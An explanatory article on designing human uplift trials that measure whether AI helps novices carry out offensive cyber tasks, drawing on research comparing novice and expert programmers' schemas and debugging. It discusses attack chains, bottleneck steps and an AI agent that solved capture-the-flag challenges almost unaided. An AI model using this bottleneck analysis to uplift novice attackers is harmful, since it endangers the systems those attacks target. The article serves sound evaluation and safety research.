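# Designing human uplift studies for offensive cyber tasks with research on novice and expert programmers

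## What does a human uplift study measure, and why does programming expertise matter to it?

A human uplift study is an experiment that compares people's performance on a task with and without access to AI. Uplift is the difference in performance that AI access causes. Researchers have run such studies in biology, law, customer service and software engineering, among other fields. For offensive cyber tasks, which involve breaking into computer systems, the question is usually whether AI lets people with little training do what once took an expert. To answer it well, researchers need some idea of what experts have that untrained people lack. Five decades of research comparing novice and expert programmers provide a large body of evidence on this.

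The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group works with the AI system being tested, while the control group may use only alternatives to it, such as ordinary web search. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers record an outcome, such as whether each person finished or how long it took. For example, if 30 of 100 people with the AI finish the task and 20 of 100 in the control group do, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points.

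Random assignment matters because nobody can observe the same person both with and without AI at the same time. If Y(1) is the score a person would get with AI and Y(0) is the score the same person would get without it, the effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but a study can observe only one of the two scores. With random assignment, the groups should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across all participants. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled might pick the AI, and their advantage would be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

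Being offered an AI is also different from using one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, separates the effect of assignment to the AI group, which includes people who hardly used the tool, from the effect among those who used it when they had access. The effect of assignment is the natural measure for questions about releasing a model to the public, where uptake will vary. For misuse, the effect among users may be more informative, since a determined attacker would presumably use whatever helps.

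The same guidelines offer a template for replacing the bare statement that "AI provides uplift" with a properly limited claim. The template covers the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and the size of the estimated change with its margin of error.

### The dispute over the word

"Uplift" implies an improvement, but AI access sometimes brings none. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human uplift studies. They kept the term because it is the common label, but called it a misnomer. The guidelines replace it with "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero, on the ground that a word that implies a direction can bias how researchers design, analyse and report a study.

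An uplift study may find that novices do worse with a language model than without one. In an early account of its methods, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, noted that language models are often wrong and may even reduce a novice's capability. A beginner may spend an hour on a bad suggestion that an expert could discard at a glance.

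Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND, an American research organisation, has applied it to any increase in human performance from AI access. The AI Safety Institute's narrower 2024 definition covers how "bad actors" might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. According to the guidelines, OpenAI rarely uses the term and, when it does, means a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold called "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI. No trial measures that expected harm directly. Uplift figures from different documents may therefore not be comparable.

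### Why test people when one can test the model?

Most AI evaluations don't involve human participants. In a benchmark, evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its outputs, usually automatically. Benchmarks are cheap, and evaluators can rerun them on every new model, but they have known faults. The answers may be in a model's training data, and once models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Even a flawless benchmark would measure what the model can do, not what a person can do with it. The person has to know what to ask, judge whether the reply is any good, and act on it.

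Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models make a cyberattack easier for a novice. The firm's experts divided an attack into discrete tasks and compared the models' performance on each with that of experts. They concluded that there may be a limited number of tasks on which a model could increase a novice's capability. As the institute acknowledged, this conclusion rested on expert judgement, and nobody had measured how people performed without a model. A human uplift study measures this and compares it with how people perform when they have a model.

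Human uplift studies take a lot of work to run. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* places them in the most intensive of three tiers of testing, for use when less intensive tests find something concerning. The institute also sees them as a way to calibrate those other tests, because they indicate how capable a model must be before it makes a meaningful difference to what people can do. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers must recruit new participants each time they test a new model.

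AI agents, which run tools and carry out many steps on their own, complicate this division of labour. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code the same challenges that human participants had attempted with 2025 chatbots. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, with little guidance and no meaningful cyber knowledge in the prompts. If a model can finish a task almost alone, its score is a good indication of what a novice could achieve with it, provided the novice can install and start the software. Human trials are most informative for tasks where the person still has to contribute something.

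### Why the concern is usually with unskilled people

Paskov and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. The EU's code of practice for developers lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming (in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour) as ways to assess a serious risk, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

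AI developers have their own reasons to run uplift studies, because many publish frameworks with capability thresholds at which they promise further testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these thresholds at the forum's member firms, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two most common kinds concern AI that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that can attack from start to finish without a human. Tests of the model alone are the obvious evidence for the second kind, but trials with people are most useful for the first, because it depends on what a person can do with the AI's help.

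One reason to study non-experts is that a lack of skill holds them back, and there are far more of them than experts. Highly skilled and well-resourced groups could do the most harm, as the forum concedes, but they may get less immediate value from AI because they already have the skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK institute commissioned RAND to run, also because little was known about how the risk is spread among attackers below expert level.

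Firms differ on whether to focus on beginners. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to a "moderately skilled" person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, whereas Microsoft's highest tier included meaningful help to a low-skilled person. A trial on complete beginners would apply much more directly to Microsoft's wording than to Amazon's. The forum also leaves open whether to worry about one person who becomes able to mount a large attack or about many novices who each gain a little and together overwhelm defenders. The firms haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant" either, so even a precise result may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

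### Challenges, chains and bottlenecks

Researchers can't ask participants to attack real systems, so they commonly use capture-the-flag challenges instead. These are security exercises in which a participant retrieves a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a practice system. Teachers and recruiters used them long before AI evaluators did. They suit experiments because success is unambiguous and a computer can check it. They are also artificial, because participants know there is a flag to find, while a real attacker facing an unknown system has no such knowledge, and there is usually no defender trying to stop them.

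A single challenge may cover only one skill, but a complete operation is an attack chain (security professionals often call it a kill chain), a sequence of dependent steps in which failure at one step blocks the rest. Uplift therefore depends heavily on which step AI improves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice who reaches a given step in a four-step chain completes it with probability 0.9, except at the third step, where the probability is 0.1. The chance of completing the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 7 per cent. If AI makes the first step certain, that chance rises to about 8 per cent. If AI instead raises the probability of completing the third step to 0.5, it rises to about 36 per cent.

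The third step in this example is a bottleneck, a step or skill without which a person can't finish the task. AI may help greatly with several other steps and still hardly change the result if it doesn't help with the bottleneck, while even modest help there can matter a lot. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend focusing measurement on "key bottleneck tasks".

Someone has to identify those tasks first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has the specific capabilities that domain experts believe would remove a bottleneck. Expert belief is a sensible place to start, but experts may misjudge where beginners get stuck because they no longer notice what they do automatically. Observing beginners directly is a useful way to check what experts believe.

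### What programmers have to do with it

Researchers have studied beginning programmers at length, and this work seems to overlap with security. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning through capture-the-flag challenges, reports that these exercises require newcomers to navigate complex sets of tools, interpret unfamiliar output and coordinate several steps, all of which people normally learn through experience. The Frontier Model Forum describes the AI assistance that worries developers as specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction. Research on programmers has long examined related questions: what experts know (including the stored patterns that psychologists call schemas), how they find out why a program isn't working as intended, and what they do when an approach fails.

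Research on programming expertise is relevant to uplift studies if unskilled people fail at offensive tasks because they lack particular skills. In that case, AI will help them to the extent that it supplies those skills or makes them unnecessary. A study that reports only how many people finished can show that AI helped, but not which gap it filled. Identifying the gap helps predict whether a model will help a given person, since a model that supplies missing facts may be no use to someone who can't tell that a command has failed. It also helps developers decide which kinds of assistance to restrict.

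Programming expertise also affects how to interpret the comparison with web search. In its early work, the AI Safety Institute found that search and language models often gave users broadly the same level of information. Where models seemed to offer more, they offered coaching and specific troubleshooting advice. If that holds generally, a novice who only lacks information should gain little from AI over search, but one who gets stuck on errors could gain much more. Research on programmers can help determine which kind of novice is typical.

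All of this assumes that offensive work draws on ordinary programming skill, and there are reasons to think it does. Sperisen and colleagues observe that unskilled attackers, or "script kiddies", used to be unable to exploit even known vulnerabilities unless more skilled programmers had prepared the malicious code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all cited results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repair, in connection with cyber capability.

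But deceiving an employee into opening an attachment takes little programming, and gathering information about a target may take little more. Even the technical parts can differ from a programmer's daily work, where the source code is usually available and the aim is to make a program behave as its designer intended. The AI Security Institute has found that models' performance varies greatly across cyber domains. People's performance may not vary in the same way, but the finding is a reason for caution about treating offensive skill as a single thing. The assumption may well hold for some steps of an attack chain and fail for others, where research on programmers would point to the wrong bottleneck.

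## What do expert programmers know that novices do not?

Like experts, people who have finished a first programming course usually know what each instruction in a short program does. One influential explanation of experts' advantage, from the early 1980s, is that they also know patterns, called schemas or plans, for recurring problems such as counting items, adding up a list or finding its largest value. How much an AI that recognises these patterns could help novices depends on whether the patterns are most of what novices lack.

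### Reading a program by its patterns

The schema account borrows from research on how people understand stories. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store "scripts" for familiar events, such as a meal at a restaurant. Someone who reads that a man sat down in a restaurant and later paid the bill will assume that he ate. Elliot Soloway's group at Yale applied this idea to computer programs.

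Détienne explains in *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) that a schema has slots, each with a usual value. The schema for a counter has slots for its starting value (usually 0), how it changes (usually by adding 1) and where it appears (usually inside a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats). Small schemas fit inside larger ones. For example, a counter, a running total and a loop that reads in numbers make up most of a schema for computing an average.

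A programmer reading code typically starts by noticing a cue, which researchers call a beacon, such as a variable named "count" or a line that sets it to 0. The cue brings the counter schema to mind, and with it the expectation that somewhere below there should be a loop containing a line that adds 1. The programmer may look for these lines or assume they are there. Two or three small schemas may suggest a larger one, which brings expectations of its own. The reader ends up thinking "this computes an average" instead of holding eight separate instructions in mind. Taking in several elements as one unit is called chunking, an idea psychologists had already used to explain expertise in chess.

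Détienne had experienced programmers read Pascal programs one instruction at a time and say what they expected next. When they met a whole-number variable named I, they expected a counter, and therefore a loop. In her recall experiments, experts remembered a counter as I when the program had named it J. One remembered a "while" loop where the program had a "repeat" loop, and another recalled a separate subprogram that had never existed. These errors suggest that the experts had stored a schema and rebuilt the details from it, rather than memorising the text. Some of these observations rest on a single participant, so other researchers had to test the idea on larger groups.

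### Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments

In the best-known test, *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge. Programming plans are schemas for stereotyped sequences of actions, and "rules of discourse" are the conventions programmers follow when they combine plans. For example, a variable's name should reflect its function, and a piece of code shouldn't do two jobs at once in a way that readers are likely to miss. A program that breaks these rules can still run correctly.

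Soloway and Ehrlich wrote programs in pairs. The "plan-like" version of each followed the conventions, and the "unplan-like" version broke at least one of them. In most pairs both versions computed the same result. One pair works out the average of some numbers that a user types in, with 99999 to mark the end of the list. In simplified form, the plan-like version runs like this:

```
set total to 0
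set count to 0
repeat
    read a number
    if the number is not 99999
        add it to total
        add 1 to count
until the number is 99999
average = total / count
```

The unplan-like version has no test inside the loop and makes up for this with odd starting values:

```
set total to -99999
set count to -1
repeat
    read a number
    add it to total
    add 1 to count
until the number is 99999
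average = total / count
```

Suppose the user types 4 and 6, then 99999 to mark the end of the input. In the plan-like version, the total reaches 10 and the count reaches 2, so the average is 5. The unplan-like version wrongly includes the end marker in both the total and the count, but it starts them at −99999 and −1, so it ends with the same total, count and average.

In the first experiment, Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from each program and asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in whatever best completed it, without telling them what the programs were for. In the program that calculates an average, the missing line set the count's starting value. A programmer who recognises a counter will write 0, which is correct in the plan-like version. In the unplan-like version, the same answer gives 3.33 as the average of 4 and 6, instead of 5.

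In the experiments reviewed in Davies's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming*, experts completed 61 per cent of the lines correctly and novices 48 per cent. The main result was that the experts did significantly better than the novices on plan-like programs, but fell to the novices' level on unplan-like ones.

This is probably because the experts' schemas led them to the wrong answer. Détienne reports that they tended to give plan-like answers even when the program was unplan-like. They saw a counter and supplied its usual starting value. To get the line right, they would have had to work through the loop by hand. The experiment doesn't show whether the experts were no better than novices at this or didn't think it necessary.

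Greater complexity doesn't seem to be the explanation. In 1983 Soloway, Ehrlich and John Black applied two established complexity measures to three versions of a program, two of which broke the conventions. One counted the program's operations and the items they acted on, and the other examined its statements and how deeply they were nested. Neither distinguished the conventional version from the others.

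The second experiment tested experts' recall. They saw each program three times and tried to write it down word for word, adding to or correcting their first attempt on the later trials. The two versions of a program differed only in a couple of "critical" lines. The experts recalled more of these lines, and recalled them earlier, from the plan-like programs. Since people generally recall the most typical members of a category first, Soloway and Ehrlich took this as evidence that plans organise experts' memory of code. Because no novices took part, the experiment couldn't show that beginners remember code differently.

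A later test with a different task gave more mixed results. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs. Experience helped only a little overall. Each additional year of Python added about 1.2 points to an overall grade with a baseline of 77. But more experienced people were more likely to make one particular error, on a program that filtered two lists and then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. Twenty-two per cent of participants gave the numbers that the filtered lists had in common instead, and one of them said that comparing the filtered lists had seemed the next logical step.

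Another of the ten programs used unconventional starting values for a sum and a product, much like Soloway and Ehrlich's own trick. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to have trouble with it, but they didn't. This may be because predicting a program's output forces people to work through the code, whereas filling in a blank line encourages them to guess what its author meant. Experts probably do depend on convention, but how much seems to vary with the task.

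### What is missing from a novice's understanding

In 1981, Beth Adelson had novices and experts recall code and examined which lines they grouped together. According to Détienne, novices grouped lines by surface features such as syntax, while experts grouped lines that served the same function. Experts also grouped lines with similar procedures. When Robert Rist asked people in 1986 to mark groups of lines that "did the same thing", experts relied almost entirely on plans, while novices used a mix of plans and syntax. Experts recall code better than novices, but a 1976 experiment by Ben Shneiderman found that this advantage disappears when a program's lines are jumbled, so it doesn't come from better memory in general.

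*Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993) reports a more detailed comparison, between 20 professional programmers with a median of seven years' experience and 20 students who had just completed a first course in Pascal. Participants studied the same 135-line program for 15 minutes, handed it back and answered 11 questions. The program processed student data, and the students' courses had covered every operation in it. The researchers paired questions that required deeper understanding with easier ones about similar material, so that they wouldn't mistake a general difference in memory for a difference in understanding.

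| What participants had to do | Experts' mean | Novices' mean | Maximum | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match procedures to those they call | 6.03 | 3.40 | 7 | Yes |
| List the procedures' names | 4.25 | 2.85 | 7 | No |
| Explain the goals of two procedures | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 | Yes |
| Describe the goals of the whole program | 6.15 | 5.50 | 7 | No |
| Label moderately complex patterns | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4 | Yes |
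| Label very simple patterns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4 | No |
| Follow data that changes its name | 3.55 | 1.43 | 7 | Yes |
| List the main variables | 4.80 | 3.90 | 7 | No |
| Place procedures in an outline | 8.8 | 6.7 | 9 | Yes |
| Match variables to procedures | 5.63 | 1.65 | 10 | Yes |
| Locate parts with a fixed position | 9.3 | 9.1 | 10 | No |

(A procedure is a named section of a program that other sections can call on.)

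Novices could state the whole program's purpose almost as well as experts, and they recognised simple patterns such as adding 1 to a counter. They had far more trouble with moderately complex patterns, such as a sort or a search, as the schema account would predict. They knew the program's overall goals and presumably what most individual lines did, but they were much less able to connect the two by saying which procedure served which goal or how. They scored 0.85 out of 4 on how two procedures worked, compared with 2.90 for experts.

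A stock of patterns does less to explain the wide gap in matching variables to procedures, where experts scored 5.63 and novices 1.65. Nobody could have known in advance which variables appeared where in this particular program. Perhaps recognising the patterns quickly left the experts more of their 15 minutes for such details, or perhaps they had better study habits. The experiment also tested what people remembered once the program was taken away, while a programmer at work can look again. On the simplest questions, both groups scored close to the maximum, which may have hidden a real difference.

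Eye-tracking studies suggest that experts also read code differently. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) calls it a consistent finding that novices tend to read code in sequence, while experts follow the order of execution and their own developing hypotheses. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, which followed an earlier study and its replication, adds further evidence. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) summarises research in which experts used beacons to find the meaningful parts of a program, while novices hardly distinguished one area from another. However, a different reading pattern doesn't guarantee better understanding, and *From Tokens to Structure* also cites work in which eye movements differed but accuracy or response time did not.

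As programmers gain expertise, they seem to become more sensitive to syntax errors as well as learning larger patterns. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, recorded the electrical brain activity of 62 Python programmers as they read lines of code, some of them grammatically invalid and others valid but implausible. More expert programmers were more sensitive to errors of form, so it would be too simple to conclude that novices attend to form and experts to meaning.

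### Do experts really start from purpose?

In a rival account, skilled readers first work out a program's control flow, which is the order in which a computer carries out instructions, including loops and branches. They then group these instructions into larger blocks, and only afterwards infer what the blocks are for. Pennington (1986) compared the two accounts in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*.

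In her first experiment, 80 professional programmers studied short programs and answered several kinds of question, including ones about control flow (such as whether one step happens before another), data flow (such as whether one variable affects another) and function (such as whether the program computes an average). They made fewer errors about control flow than about data flow or function.

Pennington also timed how fast they recognised individual lines. If experts store a program by its plans, seeing one line of a plan should speed up recognition of another line in that plan. She found that recognition sped up more when the two lines came from the same control structure, such as a loop, than when they came from the same plan.

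Forty professionals then studied longer programs and had to modify them. At first they too understood control flow best. After the modification, they understood function and data flow better than control flow, especially if they had talked aloud while they worked. Cobol programmers did better on data flow than Fortran programmers but found control flow harder to infer.

These results are evidence against the claim that experts understand a program's purpose first, but not against the existence of plans. Détienne regards the accounts as compatible because the knowledge a programmer uses depends on the language, the task and the cues in the code. All of Pennington's participants were professionals, so her experiments are better evidence of the order in which skilled people understand a program than of what beginners lack.

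Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck later used her distinction to compare experts and novices in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*. They separate a "program model", which covers the operations and their order, from a "situation model", which covers the program's goals and what happens to its data. They asked some participants to document object-oriented code, which groups data with the operations that act on it, and others to reuse the code in a new program. Among those who documented it, novices had a weaker situation model than experts, but their program model was no worse. Novices who reused the code developed their situation model as they worked.

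Novices and experts differ partly in what they do unprompted. Novices can work out what code is for when the task gives them a reason to, so a study that never gives them one may underestimate what they can do without AI.

### Plans depend on language and training

Soloway's group regarded plans as independent of any programming language, but Davies points out that almost all of their evidence came from Pascal or closely related languages. In 1988 David Gilmore and Thomas Green used colour to highlight the lines belonging to each plan while programmers looked for errors. The highlighting significantly helped Pascal programmers but not Basic programmers. Gilmore and Green argued that Basic's notation makes it harder to see what role a line plays.

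They also compared programming with chess. The patterns of attack and defence that a chess master knows are inherent in the game, so they are the same however the master learned to play. If programming plans were inherent in problems in the same way, a programmer's education shouldn't affect them. But Davies found that experience of program design largely determined how well people could pick plans out of a program. *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies* (2020) summarises later research which found that a language's features partly shape its users' plans, and that learning plans requires a sound grasp of what the language's instructions mean. It also cites evidence that plans influence how developers write programs in quite different styles of language, so they aren't specific to Pascal.

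Davies made the more basic objection that Soloway and Ehrlich used plans to explain expertise but had no independent measure of expertise to check the explanation against. When Davies compared novices, intermediates and experts, the intermediates detected plan violations about as well as the experts but took much longer. If expertise were just a growing collection of plans, the experts should have detected more. Davies concluded that experts reorganise what they know so that the most important line of a plan comes to mind first. In another of his experiments, experts recognised these lines faster and more accurately than the other groups.

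When no pattern fits, experts can also run the code in their heads, following the values of its variables step by step. Détienne observed this when code had no helpful names, familiar structure or documentation. In an experiment with Soloway, she found that experts did it even with conventional programs when they wanted to check whether two plans interfered with each other, typically in programs that compute an average. Pattern recognition therefore can't explain all of their skill, though it may explain much of their speed.

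In *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022) reviewed 187 studies published between 1977 and 2020. They describe an integrated theory of how programmers understand code, in which readers work both upwards from the code and downwards from their expectations, using background knowledge and information in the program. They also found the field badly fragmented, with no agreement on what it means to understand a program and many studies that don't build on earlier results. They call for studies of programmers who use modern practices and tools, which much of this literature predates.

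### What the schema account predicts about AI help

In a trial, a tool that only tells people which familiar pattern a piece of code follows should produce more uplift on conventional tasks than on unusual ones. Knowledge of these patterns gives experts much of their advantage on conventional code, so a novice who gets it from the tool could gain a good deal. But it gave Soloway and Ehrlich's experts no advantage on unusual code, so there the tool should help a novice little and could even do harm. For example, a beginner told that the unplan-like program above computes an ordinary average would probably set the count to 0 and get it wrong.

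Teachers and tool builders tried versions of this long before language models. In 1982 Anthony Norcio found that comments placed before meaningful groups of lines helped people fill in a missing line at the start of a group. Educational designers have since used plans to help novices write more code than they could alone, according to *PLAID* (2025), a paper on helping instructors identify plans.

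PROUST, a program from Soloway's group, checked students' code against a library of plans. On 206 solutions to one exercise, it could fully interpret 81 per cent, and in these it found 94 per cent of the errors. In the 15 per cent that it could only partly interpret, it found 37 per cent. PROUST was far more limited than today's models, but its results show how a tool that relies on familiar patterns can miss errors in code that doesn't match them.

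Naming a pattern may not be enough, even on conventional code. Students who used Bridge, a tutoring system that taught plans, were reasonably good at outlining a solution but often struggled to turn the outline into Pascal. *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, an experiment with 32 novices, also found that moving lines of code into a separate, named section could disrupt comprehension and increase visual effort. The name describes what the lines do, but the reader has to look elsewhere to see them.

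How much a tool helps novices should also depend on what they already know. Fix and colleagues' students could label the simplest patterns without help, so a tool would help them little with those and more with sorts and searches. Davies's intermediate programmers already knew the plans but were slow to use them, so they might gain little besides speed.

The prediction is weaker for current AI systems because they do much more than name patterns. A model that writes the code does the step that Bridge's students failed at. An AI agent can also run an unfamiliar program and report what it does, much as an expert would trace it by hand, and this should help most when pattern recognition fails. If novices with an agent gained as much on unusual code as on conventional code, that would suggest the agent was providing more than schemas.

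## How do novices and experts differ when a program fails?

Knowing a pattern can help a programmer notice that a line is missing, or lead them to assume it is there, so finding a mistake takes more than recognising patterns. Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it. Researchers have studied it since the 1960s, and several have compared novices with experts.

### The parts of debugging

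To debug a program, a programmer has to understand how it is meant to work, notice that something is wrong, form a hypothesis about the cause, locate the faulty code, repair it and check that the repair works. These steps don't follow a fixed order. After a failed repair, for instance, the programmer may go back to reading the program.

Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, used a fault that shows how the parts fit together. The program prints a sales report, in which a branch's number should appear only on the first line for that branch. It keeps track of this with a "flag", a variable that is either "yes" or "no". In simplified form, the relevant instructions are:

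```
if branch_changed is "yes"
    put the branch number on this line
    set branch_changed to "no"
```

In one version of the program, Vessey deleted the last of these instructions. The flag then stayed at "yes" after the first change of branch, so the number appeared on every later line.

Someone debugging this program first has to notice that the numbers repeat. A careful programmer can then rule out two plausible causes without changing the code. If the program didn't blank out the old line before filling in the next one, the numbers would also repeat in the first part of the report, which is correct. If it never updated its record of the previous branch, every sale would look like a change of branch, and the report would be full of unwanted totals. The flag is the natural thing to check next. The programmer can look for the place where the program should set it back to "no", restore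 the missing instruction, and check that the fault would explain the whole report, including the correct part.

People can get stuck while debugging for different reasons. Ducassé and Emde analysed automatic debugging systems and concluded that debugging draws on knowledge of the program as it is and as it should be, the programming language, programming in general, typical bugs and debugging techniques, though not every situation calls for all of these (cited in Michaeli and Romeike, 2019). Two beginners may therefore hand in the same broken program, one because she misunderstood the programming language and the other because he had no method for narrowing down where the bug was.

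### Vessey's study of working programmers

Vessey's participants were 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane. Eight debugged the version with the faulty branch flag. The other eight had the same fault in the customer flag, which was deeper in the program's nested conditions and so should have been harder to find. Everyone received the program, some of its input, the faulty report and a correct one.

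The programmers talked aloud as they worked. Vessey transcribed what they said, producing what psychologists call verbal protocols, and divided each one into "episodes" with a single goal, such as examining one section of the program. Verbal protocols are laborious to analyse, but they can show how a person searched as well as how long the search took.

Vessey tried two ways of identifying experts. First, managers rated the programmers, and their ratings turned out to depend mainly on how long each person had held a programming job. Vessey also classified the programmers from their transcripts by counting how often each one switched between kinds of activity, went back to check what the problem was, and moved to a different place in the material. She reasoned that people who take in code in larger chunks need to go back over things less. For each version of the program, she classed the four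 programmers with the smoothest searches as experts and the other four as novices.

The two methods agreed on only 10 of the 16 people, and the transcripts separated fast programmers from slow ones much better:

| Basis of classification | Fault | Experts' mean time | Novices' mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' ratings | Both versions | 20 min 24 s | 23 min 19 s |
| Transcripts | Both versions | 15 min 40 s | 28 min 3 s |
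| Transcripts | Branch flag | 14 min 48 s | 19 min 51 s |
| Transcripts | Customer flag | 16 min 33 s | 36 min 16 s |

(The last two rows are averages of the individual times that Vessey lists.)

The deeper fault added less than two minutes to the experts' average time and more than 16 minutes to the novices'. All five people who presented a wrong repair were classified as novices from their transcripts. The fastest programmer finished in 8 minutes 40 seconds and had been in the profession for two weeks.

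The transcript classification and the version of the fault together accounted for 73.7 per cent of the variation in debugging time, compared with 36.1 per cent for the managers' ratings. This comparison favours the transcripts because Vessey measured expertise from the same session whose length she was trying to explain. A programmer who is stuck for any reason will probably go back over the material more often and take longer. One who presents a wrong repair has to start searching again, which adds switches and time. Vessey acknowledged that the classification still needed testing on separate data to see whether it would class the same people the same way twice. Her results show that erratic searching and slow debugging went together on this task, but not that smooth searching is a stable skill that carries over to other programs.

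In the transcripts, the slower programmers spent about as long on each episode as the experts but needed more episodes, averaging 27 to the experts' 18. They also stated more hypotheses. Nine people put forward 19 hypotheses in total. The suspected cause was the failure to blank out the line in nine of these and the flag in only two, both from the same expert.

The experts' first guesses were generally no better than the novices', but in Vessey's view the experts differed in being less committed to them. Four novices settled on an explanation early and were so sure of it that they failed either to understand the program or to evaluate their proposed change. They tended to look for the instruction they believed was missing, without asking what the report would look like if it were. Vessey calls this a depth-first search, in which a person pursues one explanation until forced to give it up.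 In a breadth-first search, the programmer keeps other explanations open while learning how the program works.

Vessey also credits experts with "system thinking", by which she means building a picture of how the whole program works and placing the fault within it. One novice found the deleted instruction after about 13 and a half minutes, almost exactly the average for experts on the same version, but he didn't understand the program well enough to be sure. He spent another 25 minutes convincing himself and took longer overall than anybody else.

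A rule that counted people as experts only if they searched breadth-first and thought about the whole system matched Vessey's classification in 15 of the 16 cases. But the rule and the classification came from the same transcripts, so this match is weaker evidence than a match on new participants would be.

One of Vessey's results conflicts with the eye-tracking research, in which experts tended to follow the order of execution. Five of her eight experts read the program's sections in printed order, as did two of the novices. Two experts and four novices followed the order of execution. Vessey thought the experts were relaxed enough to let the program unfold, while the novices were anxious to reach a solution. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, and she found no sign that reading order affected success.

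### Is the difference in understanding or in method?

If experts debug better because they have a better method, it should be possible to teach novices that method or give them a tool that applies it. But a method alone may do little if experts' advantage comes from understanding programs better, since novices can't keep several explanations open unless they understand the program well enough to think of them.

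In 1986, Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson reported two experiments in which skilled and novice programmers debugged faulty programs in Logo and Pascal. The skilled programmers were faster and succeeded more often, and they formed better hypotheses after studying less of the code. Novices frequently introduced new faults while looking for the original one. Gugerty and Olson concluded that, at least for programs this simple, the skilled group's advantage came mainly from understanding the programs better. This is a reasonable inference, because someone who forms a good hypothesis after a short look at the code probably gained the advantage while reading, before any systematic search could begin.

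Gugerty and Olson's finding about hypotheses seems to contradict Vessey's, but the difference may come from the participants. Vessey's "novices" were professional programmers who could all read COBOL, the language of the program. Comprehension may vary less in such a group, so willingness to drop a bad idea could matter more. When some participants are still learning to read code, comprehension should account for more of the difference between them. If this is right, Gugerty and Olson's results are the better guide to complete beginners, and Vessey's to people with some training who are not yet good at debugging.

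The new faults also matter for measurement. A beginner who finds the original mistake but breaks something else still has a program that fails. A study that records only whether the final program works would not distinguish this person from one who never found the mistake.

In four experiments published in 1988, Irvin Katz and John Anderson studied how students who knew LISP reasonably well debugged programs. Most of the students' errors were slips, meaning that a student was unlikely to make the same error again. The students could usually fix a bug once they had found it, but they had difficulty finding the line that contained it.

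The students used several strategies to find the faulty line, and they chose differently for their own programs than for other students'. The strategy affected which lines they examined, but it made no substantial difference to how well they could judge whether a line was correct or repair it once they had settled on it. Locating a fault and repairing it therefore appear to be separate abilities, at least for people who already know the language. Showing such a person the faulty line would remove most of the difficulty. It would help a complete beginner less, because someone who doesn't know what the correct line should be can't fix it.

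Whether people are debugging their own program or someone else's also matters outside the classroom. Programmers usually know what they meant a line of their own code to do, but someone using a program from the internet or an AI has to work this out before looking for the fault.

Experts differ from novices in strategy as well as comprehension. In *Learning and Teaching Programming*, a review of research on beginners, Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003) emphasise Davies's distinction between programming knowledge, such as knowing how a loop works, and the strategies people use to apply it. They describe a 1986 experiment in which Widowski and Eyferth let people view programs only one line at a time. Experts read conventional programs in long, infrequent runs and switched to short, frequent runs when a program had an unusual structure. Novices read both kinds in the same way. Widowski and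 Eyferth suggested that experts adapt their strategy even when they have no pattern that fits. Robins and colleagues also list willingness to abandon questionable hypotheses as a trait of experts, in agreement with Vessey.

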